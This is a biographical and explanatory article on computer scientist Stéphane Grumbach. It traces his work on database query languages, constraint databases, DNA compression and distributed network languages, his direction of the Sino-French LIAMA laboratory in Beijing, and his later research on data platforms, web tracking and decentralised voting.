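# Stéphane Grumbach: from database theory at Inria to the geopolitics of data

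## Who is Stéphane Grumbach, and what did he do as a database theorist?

Stéphane Grumbach is a French computer scientist at Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology. He began in database theory, and from 1987 he published work on query languages, spatial data and DNA compression. He then spent eight years in China, as science counsellor at the French embassy and as head of LIAMA, a joint computer science laboratory in Beijing. In 2014 he joined IXXI, a complex-systems institute in Lyon, where he works on the economics and geopolitics of data.

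Few of the dates have independent support. His page on DBLP, a public bibliography of computer science, starts with two papers from 1987 and lists database theory almost without a break until 2004; Chinese venues and co-authors appear from 2005. The year of his doctorate, 1990, comes only from the Mathematics Genealogy Project, whose entry leaves the dissertation title blank. The 2014 date for Lyon comes from a biographical notice, probably written by him, that appears in the same words on the database site ODBMS.org and on the site of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin. That notice gives no year for his arrival at Inria or for his time in China. A notice from GEODE, a French research centre on the geopolitics of data, has no dates.

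English notices call Grumbach a "senior scientist". His French title, *directeur de recherche* (research director), is the higher of Inria's two grades for permanent researchers, above *chargé de recherche*. It is roughly equivalent to a full professor and does not require managing anyone.

### Mathematics and Chinese

In *Between Formal Systems and Belief Systems* (2025), an interview with Roberto V. Zicari, the editor of ODBMS.org, Grumbach recalls that he began studying Chinese in high school and later took master's degrees in mathematics and Chinese studies at the same time. The rules forbade this, but he managed to enroll in both because the university's computer system was still under development. He hesitated between diplomacy and science, chose science for its "greater intellectual freedom", and joined Inria to work on databases. He names neither the university nor the years, and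 he was recalling events from about four decades earlier.

He did his doctorate at Paris-Sud, the university at Orsay, south of Paris, under Serge Abiteboul, an Inria researcher and co-author of the textbook *Foundations of Databases*. GEODE's notice also lists stays at universities in San Diego, Toronto and Rome. A 1996 paper gives his address as the University of Toronto and Inria. Beyond the notice, the only evidence for San Diego and Rome is joint papers, with the San Diego theorist Victor Vianu between 1990 and 1995 and with several Italian colleagues from 1999. These papers are consistent with the stays but don't prove them.

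### What a query language can express, and at what cost

A relational database stores facts as rows in tables. A table of flights might hold the rows (Paris, Rome) and (Rome, Athens). Users question such tables in a formal query language, whose expressive power is the set of questions that can be stated in it. The basic query language in database theory is first-order logic, which combines conditions with "and", "or", "not", "for some" and "for every". Relational algebra, the core of the commercial language SQL, has the same power. A first-order query can find every pair of cities (x, y) connected with one change, meaning that for some z, both (x, z) and (z, y) are flights. Longer formulas can handle two changes, or ten, but no single formula can find all the cities that a traveller can reach with any number of changes. Roughly, this is because a formula has a fixed number of variables and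 can compare only a limited number of rows at once, while a route can always be longer.

Theorists usually measure the difficulty of evaluating queries by data complexity, which is how the time or memory needed grows with the database when the query is held fixed. More expressive languages tend to need more of both, because a program that evaluates a language must handle every query users can write in it, including the hardest. First-order queries are easy to evaluate. They fall in the class AC⁰, which suits parallel machines well because its problems can be solved by circuits of fixed depth, with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the data. Recursion, as in the rule language Datalog, makes the flight question expressible and raises the complexity to polynomial time. Variables that range over whole sets of rows can raise it to exponential time, since n rows have 2ⁿ subsets.

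Much of Grumbach's work in these years is a search for languages that gain some useful power without paying too much for it.

### Nested data and duplicates

Ordinary tables hold atomic values, such as one city or one number. COL, which Grumbach designed with Abiteboul, is a rule language for nested data, where an entry may itself be a set or a record. DBLP lists it from 1987, with a journal version, *A Rule-Based Language with Functions and Sets*, in 1991. COL extends Datalog with functions whose values are sets, and rules fill these sets one element at a time. Suppose a table of parents holds (Anna, Marc) and (Anna, Léa). The rule "y belongs to children(x) if x is a parent of y" then builds children(Anna) = {Marc, Léa}, and another rule can treat that set as a single value, for instance to find two people with the same children. A rule that uses the whole set can run only after every rule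 that adds to it has finished; otherwise it works from an incomplete set. COL's semantics therefore requires programs whose rules can be divided into layers, each completed before the next begins. With nested data, programs may also again have to consider the 2ⁿ subsets of n values, and in his papers with Vianu, Grumbach looked for restricted languages over nested data that stay tractable.

Working database systems also differ from the textbook model in that they often keep duplicate rows, because removing them takes time. A collection that keeps duplicates is called a bag. Grumbach and Tova Milo published an algebra for bags in 1993, the same year that Leonid Libkin and Limsoon Wong published their own work on the subject. The four combined their results in 1996 in *Query Languages for Bags*, which defines each operation by what it does to the number of copies. Union adds the copies, difference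 subtracts them (stopping at zero), and product multiplies them.

These operations let a query count. Suppose R has three distinct rows and S has two. Pairing every row of R with every row of R and keeping only the left half of each pair gives three copies of each row of R. Doing the same with R and S gives two copies of each. Subtracting the second bag from the first leaves one copy of each row. In general, something remains exactly when R has more rows than S. Relational algebra cannot express this comparison. One probabilistic proof uses the fact that a relational algebra query with a yes-or-no answer and no constants is true of almost all large databases or of almost none, whereas the comparison of R with S is true half the time.

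Grumbach and colleagues show that, on bags without nesting, the bag algebra has the same expressive power as relational algebra with arithmetic and a summation operator. Allowing duplicates therefore adds only the ability to calculate with numbers. This increases complexity moderately. Some queries fall outside AC⁰, but a machine can evaluate any query with working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the size of the data.

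Bag queries still cannot answer the flight question, however. For any bag query over unordered data, there is a length beyond which the query cannot distinguish one long ring of nodes from two separate rings half as long, so it cannot test whether a graph is connected. Bag queries also cannot test whether a table has an even number of rows unless the data are ordered, in which case a query can look for a row with as many rows up to and including it as after it. Adding an operator that forms all sub-bags makes the missing queries expressible, but the natural method of evaluation then needs exponential space for transitive closure (the flight question). Better methods had reduced this to polynomial space by 1996, but nobody knew whether the exponential time could also be reduced.

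### Storing regions as formulas

A map poses a harder problem than duplicates because a country contains infinitely many points, which no table can list. In *Constraint query languages*, Paris Kanellakis, Gabriel Kuper and Peter Revesz had proposed making each row a conjunction of constraints that represents all the points satisfying it. Grumbach developed the theory with Jianwen Su of the University of California, Santa Barbara, in a series of papers from 1994. In *Finitely Representable Databases*, Grumbach and Su (1997) required that such a system give infinite data a finite representation and that a reasonable set of queries be tractable.

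Take a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The database stores it as

x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 10.

To find the part of it that lies at x ≥ 6, the system just adds that condition. The constraint x ≥ 0 becomes redundant, which leaves

x ≥ 6 and y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 10.

This is a smaller triangle with corners at (6, 0), (10, 0) and (6, 4). Its two short sides are each 4 units long, so its area is 8, compared with 50 for the original. The system never handled individual points.

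Questions with "for some" require one more step, which is to eliminate the extra variable. For example, a value of x occurs in the small triangle exactly when x ≥ 6 and, for some y, 0 ≤ y ≤ 10 − x. Such a y exists exactly when x ≤ 10, so the answer is 6 ≤ x ≤ 10, again a plain formula that the database can store. Logicians call this step quantifier elimination. It works for comparisons over the rational numbers and, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, for polynomial constraints over the reals. It fails for whole numbers with addition, where "x is even" means that x = z + z for some z, and no formula without z is equivalent.

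The main theorems of Grumbach and Su concern a simpler setting than the triangle above, in which constraints may compare coordinates with each other or with constants but may not add them. In the plane this gives points, segments, rectangles, and triangles with one side along the diagonal x = y. First-order queries over such regions can test whether a region is convex, and whether some fixed number of convex pieces can cover it. They cannot test:

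- whether a region of two or more dimensions is connected;
- whether it has a hole, or exactly one;
- whether a single continuous path can run along every segment of a drawing exactly once;
- whether a continuous deformation of the space can turn one region into another, even on a line;
- whether a finite set has an even number of elements, or which nodes of a graph a path joins.

Comparing the sizes of two areas is also impossible, for a different reason. Formulas built only from comparisons give the same answer when the axes are stretched unevenly, but such stretching can change which area is larger.

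The proof that first-order queries cannot test connectivity turns a question about bits into a drawing. For the six bits 1 0 1 0 1 1, a line starts at the origin, climbs one unit for each 1 and runs level for each 0, so it ends at height four, the number of 1s. A vertical bar on the right-hand edge runs from height 3.5 upwards, and further segments connect everything else in the drawing to either the line or the bar. The drawing is then connected exactly when the line meets the bar, which happens when more than half the bits are 1. An AC⁰ circuit is enough to produce the drawing. If a first-order query could test connectivity, another AC⁰ circuit could evaluate it, and the two together would decide whether more than half the bits are 1. Complexity theorists had already proved that no AC⁰ circuit can do that.

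Grumbach and Su report that the limit carries over from the simple setting to constraints with addition, like x + y ≤ 10, as long as the number of additions in each constraint has a bound. They then extended the list to polynomial constraints, building on a result by Michael Benedikt and colleagues.

Recursion removes most of these obstacles. Datalog rules can test whether a region is connected by starting from one point and repeatedly adding every point that a straight horizontal, vertical or diagonal move inside the region can reach. When no new points appear, the region is connected if all of its points have been added. The number of rounds depends on how many turns the region has, so no formula of fixed length can perform the test. Grumbach and Su prove that Datalog with negation expresses exactly the queries over comparison constraints that are computable in polynomial time and unaffected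 by stretching. In the 2025 interview, Grumbach singles out this kind of theorem, an equivalence between what a language can express and how much computation it takes, and goes on to compare it with the limits that belief places on politics.

With addition, recursive queries may never terminate. The rule "if x is in S, so is x + 1", started from 0, runs forever, and no finite formula describes the set it builds. *Reachability and Connectivity Queries in Constraint Databases* (2003) still describes connectivity as something the standard languages cannot express, though closed languages could in principle. Grumbach and Su also prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether two first-order queries over such databases always give the same answer, so an optimiser cannot always check whether one query can safely replace another.

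Grumbach nevertheless helped build DEDALE, a prototype database for spatial data stored as linear constraints. It first appears in DBLP in 1997, and a paper on complex spatial queries followed in 1998. His co-authors were Philippe Rigaux, Michel Scholl and Luc Segoufin. According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project, Grumbach supervised the doctorates of Segoufin, in 1999, and Zoé Lacroix, who worked with him on evaluating linear-constraint queries, in 1996. The group was still publishing on the implementation in 2003.

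### Compressing DNA

The work that Grumbach's biographies mention by name is on DNA compression, which he did with Fariza Tahi, the third of his doctoral students (1997). DNA is a text in four letters, A, C, G and T, so two bits per letter are enough to store it, and the difficulty is in using fewer. Grumbach and Tahi (1994), in *A New Challenge for Compression Algorithms*, start from the failure of general-purpose compressors on genetic sequences. Rivals, Dauchet and colleagues (1996), in *Compression and genetic sequence analysis*, attribute this failure to differences in how the texts repeat. Repeats in ordinary prose are short and close together, while those in DNA can be very long and very far apart.

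DNA has two strands that run in opposite directions, with A paired with T and C with G. A stretch may therefore also recur as its reverse complement, with each letter swapped for its partner and the order reversed. For example, GATTACAGGCTC takes 24 bits at two bits a letter. Swapping its letters gives CTAATGTCCGAG, and reversing that gives GAGCCTGTAATC. A general compressor finds little in common between the two stretches and uses another 24 bits for the second. Biocompress, the program that Grumbach and Tahi presented in 1993, can replace the second stretch with a pointer to the 12 letters starting at position 1 and an instruction to reverse and complement them.

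The pointer saves space only if it is shorter than the letters it replaces. According to *A Simple Statistical Algorithm for Biological Sequence Compression* (Cao, Dix and colleagues, 2007), Biocompress writes the position and length in Fibonacci code, which gives small numbers short codes. The position 1 takes two bits and the length 12 takes six, so with a bit or two to mark the pointer and its direction, the total is about 10 bits instead of 24. If the original were at position 5,000, the position alone would take 19 bits and the pointer would be longer than the letters it replaces, so a distant repeat saves space only if it is long. Where Biocompress finds no repeat, it uses two bits per letter. Its successor, Biocompress-2, instead predicts each letter from the two before it.

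The gains were small. Grumbach and Tahi (1993), in *Compression of DNA sequences*, call their results "not satisfactory", though "far beyond classical algorithms". On the human beta-globin region, a common test sequence, Biocompress-2 needs 1.88 bits a letter, a saving of 6 per cent. Later programs did better, but their savings were still modest. *Compressing DNA sequence databases with coil* (2008) gives an average saving of 13.7 per cent for DNACompress, perhaps the best of Biocompress-2's successors at the time. Kryukov, Ueda and colleagues (2020), in *Sequence Compression Benchmark (SCB) database*, found that nearly all databases still used gzip, a general-purpose program, rather than such specialised tools.

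Grumbach's biographical notice credits him with "the first compression algorithm" for DNA sequences, which is close to right but too broad. Kryukov and colleagues trace the idea of compressing biological sequences to a 1986 paper by Walker and Willett, and call Biocompress the first practical compressor. Cao and colleagues call it the earliest special-purpose DNA algorithm they could find, and *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks* also dates the field from it. Powell, Dowe and colleagues (1998), in *Discovering simple DNA sequences by compression*, describe a scheme by Milosavljevic and Jurka from the same year as Biocompress that also uses pointers to earlier runs. Rivals and colleagues say that three groups, including their own, started simultaneously, but they mean compression as a way to analyse sequences, and they had an interest in claiming credit. "The first practical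 compressor made for DNA" would be a fair description of Biocompress, but Tahi deserves as much credit for it as Grumbach, and the notice doesn't mention Tahi.

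## What did he do in China?

Grumbach moved out of research when Inria's president asked him to lead its international relations department. He explains in *Between Formal Systems and Belief Systems* that he accepted because the job brought back interests he had put aside for databases. The job led to a post at the French embassy in Beijing as science counsellor, the diplomat responsible for scientific cooperation. He had wanted to live in China since high school. He then moved to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's main public research organisation, where he headed LIAMA.

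### Dating the eight years

His biographies don't give the years of his stay, but other documents narrow them down. A staff list that LIAMA posted in September 2005 includes him as a senior scientist in databases. He had probably left the embassy by then, since his biographies put the embassy before the Academy. In January 2009 he signed an article as LIAMA's director, and papers from April 2009 still give his address there. If the eight years were continuous, they began between spring 2001 and September 2005 and ended between spring 2009 and September 2013. By 2012 most of his co-authors in DBLP are French, which suggests that he was back by then. A 2014 speaker biography from SECAN-Lab, a research group in Luxembourg, describes the stay as over.

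Marc Jaeger, a computer graphics specialist, was French director from January 2002 to January 2006, according to his CV on a website of CIRAD, the French agricultural research centre for developing countries. Grumbach therefore became French director between January 2006 and January 2009, though he may not have succeeded Jaeger directly.

He published little in the early years. DBLP lists one paper each for 2004, 2006 and 2007. It lists none for 2005 or 2008, but in those years he co-edited the proceedings of conferences in Kunming and Beijing.

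### How LIAMA worked

Inria and the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded LIAMA in 1997. Grumbach tells its history in a one-page article in *The Sensor Web* (2009), an issue of ERCIM News, the magazine of a consortium of European research institutes. He credits its creation to Ma Songde, who had studied and worked in France in the 1980s and then returned to direct the Academy's Institute of Automation. LIAMA began as an offshoot of that institute's pattern recognition laboratory, so image analysis was an important subject from the start.

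It had a French and a Chinese director. In 2005 these were Jaeger and Baogang Hu of the Institute of Automation, and a deputy, Shi Li, handled administration. The team had just over 40 members, mostly students, with only 11 senior researchers or engineers. In 2004, 27 people, including visitors and the permanent French staff, spent a total of 104.5 months there. The director's work was partly practical. In his curriculum vitae, Jaeger mentions a twice-monthly newsletter, which he mostly wrote himself, and agreements with the French embassy, hotels and Air France.

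The basic unit was a project that linked teams from the two countries. Hu coordinated GreenLab, which modelled plant growth and drew researchers from the Institute of Automation, CIRAD and INRA, the French agricultural research institute. A remote sensing project involved the Institute of Automation and BRGM, the French geological survey. The partners could also divide responsibility for a single job. In *Post doc position posting*, Vania Joloboff (2008) advertised a position in FORMES, a software project of Inria and Tsinghua University. The successful candidate would work at Tsinghua, in Beijing, but apply to Inria and be employed under its conditions.

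By early 2009 LIAMA had run more than 100 projects. Seven French researchers from Inria and CNRS, France's general research council, were then spending several years in Beijing, four of them at Tsinghua. Grumbach thought these long stays strengthened the laboratory by building trust. As evidence he noted that the Institute of Automation had been the first in the Academy to give a foreign researcher a permanent post. He was describing his own laboratory and inviting institutions to get in touch, so the article is reliable on names and numbers but less so on how well the cooperation worked.

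### The changes of 2008

In June 2008, by Grumbach's account, China's Ministry of Science and Technology made LIAMA a national centre for international research. The unveiling ceremony followed on 2 July, according to the ministry's report, *Vice Minister SHANG Attends the Unveiling Ceremony of State-level International Joint Research*. The French ambassador, Hervé Ladsous, and Ma, by then a former vice minister and former Chinese director of LIAMA, both spoke. The vice minister, Shang Yong, asked the French government for more support.

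In October, LIAMA became a consortium open to other European institutions and to companies. Tsinghua joined on the Chinese side, together with the Academy's institutes of automation, software and computing technology. France Telecom was the first company to join. Despite the article's title, "Sino-French IT Lab in Beijing Opens to European Institutions", Grumbach names no new European institute from outside France, so at that stage the consortium was mostly inviting them to join.

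It isn't clear how much of this was Grumbach's doing. The ministry's notice doesn't mention him, and he doesn't say in his own article who proposed the consortium.

Other Europeans joined later. *CWI joins Sino-European Research Network LIAMA* (2014), an April notice in ERCIM News, announced that CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, had joined. It counted 11 Chinese and 12 European institutes in LIAMA, whereas CWI's own announcement gives 11 and 9. CWI's researchers were to work on two projects, one on breaking ciphers and the other on safer embedded systems. Both notices call CWI a "founding member", which probably refers to the consortium, since LIAMA had been founded 17 years earlier.

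Earlier that year, Beijing Review (2014) had still described LIAMA as a Sino-French laboratory and presented it, along with the Institut Pasteur in Shanghai, as a model of research excellence. What happened to LIAMA after 2014 is unclear.

### Programming a network with rules

In Beijing, Grumbach applied database languages to communication networks. Programmers normally write detailed instructions for each machine and hope that the machines together produce the right result. It would be easier to describe the result for the whole network and derive the instructions from that. Others had already begun to do this. TinyDB, for instance, let users query a network of sensors in a form of SQL, and researchers had written routing protocols as recursive queries. In *On the distributed evaluation of recursive queries over graphs* (2009), Grumbach, Wang and Wu tried to develop the missing theory of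 what such queries mean and how much communication they need.

Grumbach and Wang (2010) presented their language in *Netlog, a Rule-Based Language for Distributed Programming*. Netlog extends Datalog, the recursive rule language, with two symbols. The sign @ marks the machine that holds a fact, and an upward arrow sends a new fact to a neighbour. Every machine runs the same rules, using only the facts it holds. The machines alternate between applying the rules and exchanging messages until no new facts appear.

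Suppose four machines stand in a line, A–B–C–D, and each starts with nothing but a list of its neighbours. Two rules are enough for them to find routes to one another:

1. If x has a link to d, then x stores the route "to reach d, send to d".
2. If h stores the route "to reach d, send to z", then h sends "to reach d, send to h" to each of its neighbours except z.

In Netlog's notation, where G stands for a link and T for a route, these are

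T(@x, d, d) :- G(@x, d)

↑T(@x, h, d) :- T(@h, z, d); G(@h, x); x ≠ z

The table shows the new routes that each machine stores at each stage.

| Machine | Rule 1 | First exchange | Second exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B via B | C via B | D via B |
| B | A via A, C via C | D via C | none |
| C | B via B, D via D | A via B | none |
| D | C via C | B via C | A via C |

After two exchanges, every machine has a route to the other three. This takes six messages if machines send only new routes. No machine has a map of the network. For example, A stores only that anything for D should go to B. B then passes it to C. The exception for z in the second rule prevents A from offering B a route to D that runs through B.

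In a network with loops, a machine may receive a second route to a destination it can already reach. Grumbach and colleagues' program for the general case therefore has five rules. The extra rules hold each incoming route as a candidate, discard it if the machine already has a route to that destination, and keep stored routes from one round to the next. The team ran its examples on a system called Netquest.

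Grumbach and colleagues prove that a procedure can translate any query in first-order logic, with or without recursion, into a Netlog program that computes the same answer, so programmers don't have to write the local rules by hand. The proofs assume that machines don't move and that no message gets lost. This simplifies the problem considerably, since much of the difficulty of real routing is coping with broken links.

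### Answering with few messages

A method can give correct answers and still send far too many messages. For example, the question "is some machine linked directly to all the others?" has two variables, x for the candidate and y for each of the others. In the simplest method, the machine with the question broadcasts it to the network. Every machine then substitutes itself for x and broadcasts the narrower question, "is every other machine linked to me?" Any machine that isn't linked to the sender replies to say so. If no reply has come after enough time for one to arrive, the sender concludes that the answer is yes.

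Grumbach and colleagues show that the wait is at most 2 × diameter × w rounds, where the diameter is the greatest distance between two machines and w is the number of variables and constants in the query. The line of four has a diameter of 3, so the wait for this question is at most 12 rounds. The problem is the number of messages. With n machines and v variables, the bound for each machine grows as nᵛ⁺¹, which is on the order of a billion for 1,000 machines and two variables. This is an upper limit for a deliberately naive method, but it shows why a better one was worth looking for.

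One remedy was to restrict the language, so Grumbach and colleagues defined local versions of both logics. In these, if no machine has more than a set number of links, each machine sends a fixed number of messages of fixed size, however large the network. The local version with recursion can still build a spanning tree, which connects all the machines without loops, or find a route on demand, but it may need a number of rounds proportional to the number of machines.

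Another approach was to keep all of first-order logic and find a better method. In *Logical locality entails frugal distributed computation over graphs*, Grumbach and Wu (2009) call a method "frugal" if each link carries only short messages, and the number of them stays below a fixed limit as the network grows. A short message has a length proportional to log n, where n is the number of machines. That is about the space needed to write down a machine's identifier, which takes 20 bits in a network of a million machines.

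Their example is checking whether a network contains at least two different triangles, where a triangle is three machines all linked to one another. Machines can't settle this by looking only at their surroundings, because the two triangles may be far apart, but they can settle it with a little counting. One triangle covers three machines and two different triangles cover at least four, so the answer is yes exactly when four or more machines belong to a triangle. Each machine can check whether it belongs to one by comparing its list of neighbours with its neighbours' lists. The machines then add up the results along a tree that leads to the machine that started the query, and stop counting at four. In this last step, each link of the tree carries a single number from 0 to 4, whatever the size of the network.

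Grumbach and Wu prove that this works for every first-order question if no machine has more than a fixed number of links. It works because of the same weakness that prevents first-order questions from testing whether a network is connected. Their answers depend only on how many machines have each kind of surroundings, out to some fixed distance, and differences between counts above some threshold don't matter. The limit on links also limits the number of kinds of surroundings, so the totals fit into a fixed number of messages.

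They also prove the result for planar networks, which can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing links, even if one machine has thousands of neighbours. This proof is much harder. It divides the network into overlapping bands by distance from the machine that issued the query, and evaluates the local parts of the query band by band. Both results extend to first-order logic with counting.

### What diplomacy changed

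This work shows little sign of the subject Grumbach took up next. In the 2025 interview he says he began to think seriously about the social and political effects of digital technology while he was a diplomat. Years of work on scientific cooperation led him to ask how digital platforms would change relations between nations, and in particular who would hold information and power. He recalls that few academics were then asking such questions, because social scientists knew little about digital technology and computer scientists cared mainly about performance.

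He calls the change a "natural continuation" of his earlier interest in other cultures and in geopolitics. He also says he had not yet connected the new questions with his research on databases, and his publications are consistent with this. His papers from Beijing are about networks, graphs and moving objects, and his first title on platforms in DBLP dates from 2014.

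## How did he come to study the data economy in Lyon?

Grumbach's first known publication on data as a source of power was "Les données, puissance du futur" ("Data, the power of the future"), an article in Le Monde on 7 January 2013. He wrote it with Stéphane Frénot, a computer scientist at INSA Lyon, an engineering school. According to DBLP, they had already published a paper together in 2012, on ranking microblog posts inside a web browser. Grumbach joined IXXI, the Rhône-Alpes Complex Systems Institute, in 2014.

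IXXI, at ENS Lyon, links CNRS and Inria with seven universities and schools in the region. According to ENS Lyon's page *Institut rhônalpin des Systèmes Complexes*, the institute hosts resident teams, funds small interdisciplinary projects twice a year and has set up a second-year master's course in modelling complex systems. The page doesn't list the institute's director.

A complex system has many interacting parts, and its behaviour is hard to predict from the parts alone. For example, a traffic jam can form without an accident because each driver brakes slightly harder than the one in front. In *Between Formal Systems and Belief Systems*, Grumbach applies this idea to politics. He describes political systems as constrained by their own past and constantly working to keep order inside, often by pushing disorder outside.

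Grumbach was deputy director of IXXI before he became its director, some time between June 2014 and 2016. SECAN-Lab described him as "adjunct director", or deputy, in June 2014. By 2016 he was director, according to the Haus der Kulturen der Welt, a Berlin arts centre where he taught a seminar that year. The centre mentioned no post at IXXI in its notice of October 2020, but it may simply have left it out. GEODE and his publisher, Dunod, call him a former director in undated notices, so the year he stepped down is unknown.

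He also headed Dice ("Data on the Internet at the Core of the Economy"), an Inria research group that IXXI hosted. Its blog covered the data economy and the worldwide effects of platforms. According to OpenEdition's catalogue entry, *Data of the Internet at the Core of the Economy* (2014), the blog went online in March 2014 and has been inactive since March 2015. The group outlasted the blog, and the Berlin notice still lists Grumbach as its head in 2016. It isn't clear when Dice ended or who all its members were. Its slides from June 2014 carry the names of Frénot and Grumbach, and Aurélien Faravelon and Robert Riemann wrote papers with Grumbach over the next three years.

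### How a platform gains power

Grumbach set out his argument briefly in *Intermediation Platforms, an Economic Revolution* (2014), an ERCIM News article, and at length in *Qu'est-ce que l'intermédiation algorithmique ?* ("What is algorithmic intermediation?", 2015). An intermediation platform is an online service that matches people with other people, goods or information. It connects the two sides of a market, such as drivers and passengers, and neither side will join without the other.

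Platforms get around this problem by charging the two sides differently. Grumbach's example is the payment card, for which consumers pay a small annual fee while merchants pay in proportion to their sales. Search engines and social networks charge their users nothing and earn money from advertisers. A platform has to keep its prices low at first and can raise them once its position is secure.

Matching depends on information, so whoever knows most about both sides does it best. A platform starts with primary data, which it doesn't produce itself. A search engine copies web pages, for example, and a social network stores what its users upload. Users then create secondary data, which are records of what they looked for and chose, and the platform generally has exclusive rights to these. If most people who search for "jaguar" click on a page about the car, only the search engine has those clicks,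 even though any competitor can copy the page. It can use them to rank the page higher.

The platform also collects data on how well its system works. In an A/B test, it shows two versions of a page to similar groups of users and keeps the one that gets the better result.

Better matching attracts more users, who leave more traces. Outside companies then want to offer their services on the platform, which makes it more useful and attracts more people. Grumbach says that a platform's power grows roughly with the square of its number of users. One way to see why is to count the possible matches: 100 drivers and 1,000 passengers make 100,000 pairs, and doubling both groups makes 400,000. Venture capital adds to the pressure to grow, because investors back many companies and make their money on the few that win. By Grumbach's count, three of the world's five most valuable companies in September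 2015 were leaders in algorithmic intermediation.

But the square law exaggerates the advantage of size, because many of the possible matches are useless. A passenger in Lyon gains nothing from another thousand drivers in Beijing. Grumbach wrote that Uber's service depended little on local conditions and that it could eliminate local operators. But the following year, Uber sold its Chinese business to Didi, a local rival.

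A platform that becomes dominant can cut older intermediaries off from their customers. If a search engine shows the weather above its list of links, fewer people visit the forecaster's site, and the forecaster also loses their data. Taxi companies used to vouch for their drivers, but on a platform passengers and drivers rate each other. Grumbach concluded that power moves down to the users and up to the platform, at the expense of the organisations in between. He expected this to happen wherever two groups need each other, including in teaching, health care and public administration.

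Grumbach also praised the quality of platforms' services and thought that sharing cars and other goods could save resources. He wrote that platforms respect the principles of French public service, which are continuity, equal access and adaptation to change. That seems too generous, since a public service has legal duties to its users, while a platform can close an account or rewrite its terms. His own account also suggests that users gain less power than he says. They get more choice, but the platform decides which options they see. They exchange their data for services under rules that can change, and drivers have to compete for ratings.

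### Are data like coal?

The Le Monde article described data as "a resource little different from commodities such as coal and iron ore", as quoted by the French economist and statistician Michel Volle in his blog post *How to use Big Data* (16 April 2013). Volle thought the comparison misleading because it encourages people to judge data by volume.

Volle argued that data, unlike coal, exist only because an observer has chosen what to measure. A shop that records only its sales, for example, can't learn from those records why other customers left without buying anything. Data also have to be interpreted before anyone can act on them. Analysis alone finds correlations, and it takes a theory of the subject to identify causes. Volle pointed to intelligence agencies, for which a few well-chosen data are worth more than a mass that nobody can interpret. But he agreed with Grumbach and Frénot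 that data are a resource, and an important issue, for people who know how to use them.

Neither of them seems to have replied. Volle's post has no comments, and in 2015 Grumbach was still calling data a "matière première", or raw material.

The argument about platforms holds without the comparison to coal, though, as long as traces improve matching, rivals lack access to them, and users prefer the better service. In some ways the differences help the argument, because a search engine can use the same clicks many times, while a furnace burns a lump of coal once. Volle's point about selection also fits well, because the platform is the observer that decides what to record.

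His point about theory is a more serious challenge, but it affects some uses of data more than others. An A/B test is an experiment, so it can establish that one page works better than another even if nobody knows why. Theory matters more when a platform's data are used to learn about the outside world. In his ERCIM News article, Grumbach cited Google Flu, which estimated the spread of influenza from searches, as a platform that was ahead of the US health authorities. But in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates had peaked at about twice the official figure, and Google stopped publishing them in 2015. People worried by news reports also search for flu, and a count of searches can't distinguish them from people who are ill.

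### Measuring where the data go

Grumbach and his colleagues also tried to measure how concentrated the platforms were. In *From Data to Intermediation*, the Dice slides from June, Grumbach (2014) classed all 30 of the world's most visited websites as intermediation platforms. This is weak evidence of the platforms' importance, because the definition covers almost any large site. He also reported that the top site had ten times the traffic of the fifteenth, which is better evidence of concentration.

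The ERCIM News article includes a map of estimated data flows between countries, based on the ten most visited websites in each. These sites accounted for about a third of the activity of the top 500. Most countries, including those in Europe, sent most of their data to the United States. Grumbach concluded that Europe was becoming more dependent on American platforms every day, and wrote that Europe had developed no platforms of its own. That was an overstatement, since Spotify and the French car-pooling service BlaBlaCar already existed.

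Faravelon, Frénot and Grumbach (2016), in *Chasing data in the Intermediation Era*, ranked intermediaries by how abstract they are, meaning how far removed they are from any specific service. A search engine, which can lead to almost anything, would rank above a car-pooling site. They examined traffic data from sources such as Alexa, a web analytics company whose sample came from users who had installed its software in their browsers. They found only a few important platforms, based in a few countries, and concluded that the more abstract ones had more influence. They considered this a security problem as well as an economic one, because people and societies increasingly rely on these companies for their safety.

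*A Cartography of Web Tracking using DNS Records* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2019) later used much better data to study trackers in China. A tracker is a service, usually run by another company, that a website builds into its pages and that records visits for advertising or statistics. Grumbach's co-authors included researchers at the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing, one of the institutes that had joined LIAMA in 2008.

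The study used logs from the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. When someone opens a news site with two trackers, the browser normally looks up three addresses, first the site's and then the trackers'. The logs therefore show which trackers appear with which sites. A large Chinese internet provider supplied its logs for two days in July 2015, with about 150 billion records from 18.5 million IP addresses.

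Su and colleagues processed the logs in several steps:

1. They combined the lists used by ad blockers into a list of 74,855 domains that belong to trackers and advertisers.
2. They removed addresses that several people seemed to share, which they recognised by the high rate of requests. This eliminated 29.2 per cent of the addresses.
3. They treated requests from the same address as one session if the gaps between them were less than five seconds.
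4. From each session they kept the first ordinary site and the trackers that came after it.

They also had to allow for caching. A computer stores addresses for a while instead of requesting them each time, so many repeat visits don't appear in the logs.

Just 26 trackers accounted for 90 per cent of the tracking. The conference version, *Web Tracking Cartography with DNS Records* (2018), gives the same figure. More than 75 per cent of sessions went to Chinese services, yet American trackers did about 87 per cent of the tracking. Their share was almost the same on Chinese sites as on American ones. China blocks several large American advertising companies, including Google and Facebook, so Su and colleagues suggest that American dominance may be even greater in countries with fewer restrictions.

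These figures count requests, however, and a request shows only that a page called for a tracker, not how much information the tracker received or whether the connection went through. The American share would also be too high if the lists missed many Chinese trackers, a risk the team reduced by adding a list made for China. Volle's objection applies more here than to the theory of platforms, because the number of requests doesn't show what anyone can learn from them. Su and colleagues partly address this objection by classifying the information trackers collect, and they find that American and Chinese trackers collect roughly the same types.

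### Voting without a central server

With Riemann, Grumbach worked on the opposite kind of system, in which no one collects everyone's data. Their main example was online voting. If a single server counts the votes, whoever controls it may be able to read them or change the result. *Distributed Protocols at the Rescue for Trustworthy Online Voting* (Riemann and Grumbach, 2017) cites security studies of internet voting in Estonia and in New South Wales, where researchers had found flaws during a live election. Riemann and Grumbach looked for alternatives in which voters' own computers share the work, much as Bitcoin's users keep its accounts without a bank. They thank Frénot and Faravelon for discussions of voting protocols, so the subject evidently interested others around Dice too.

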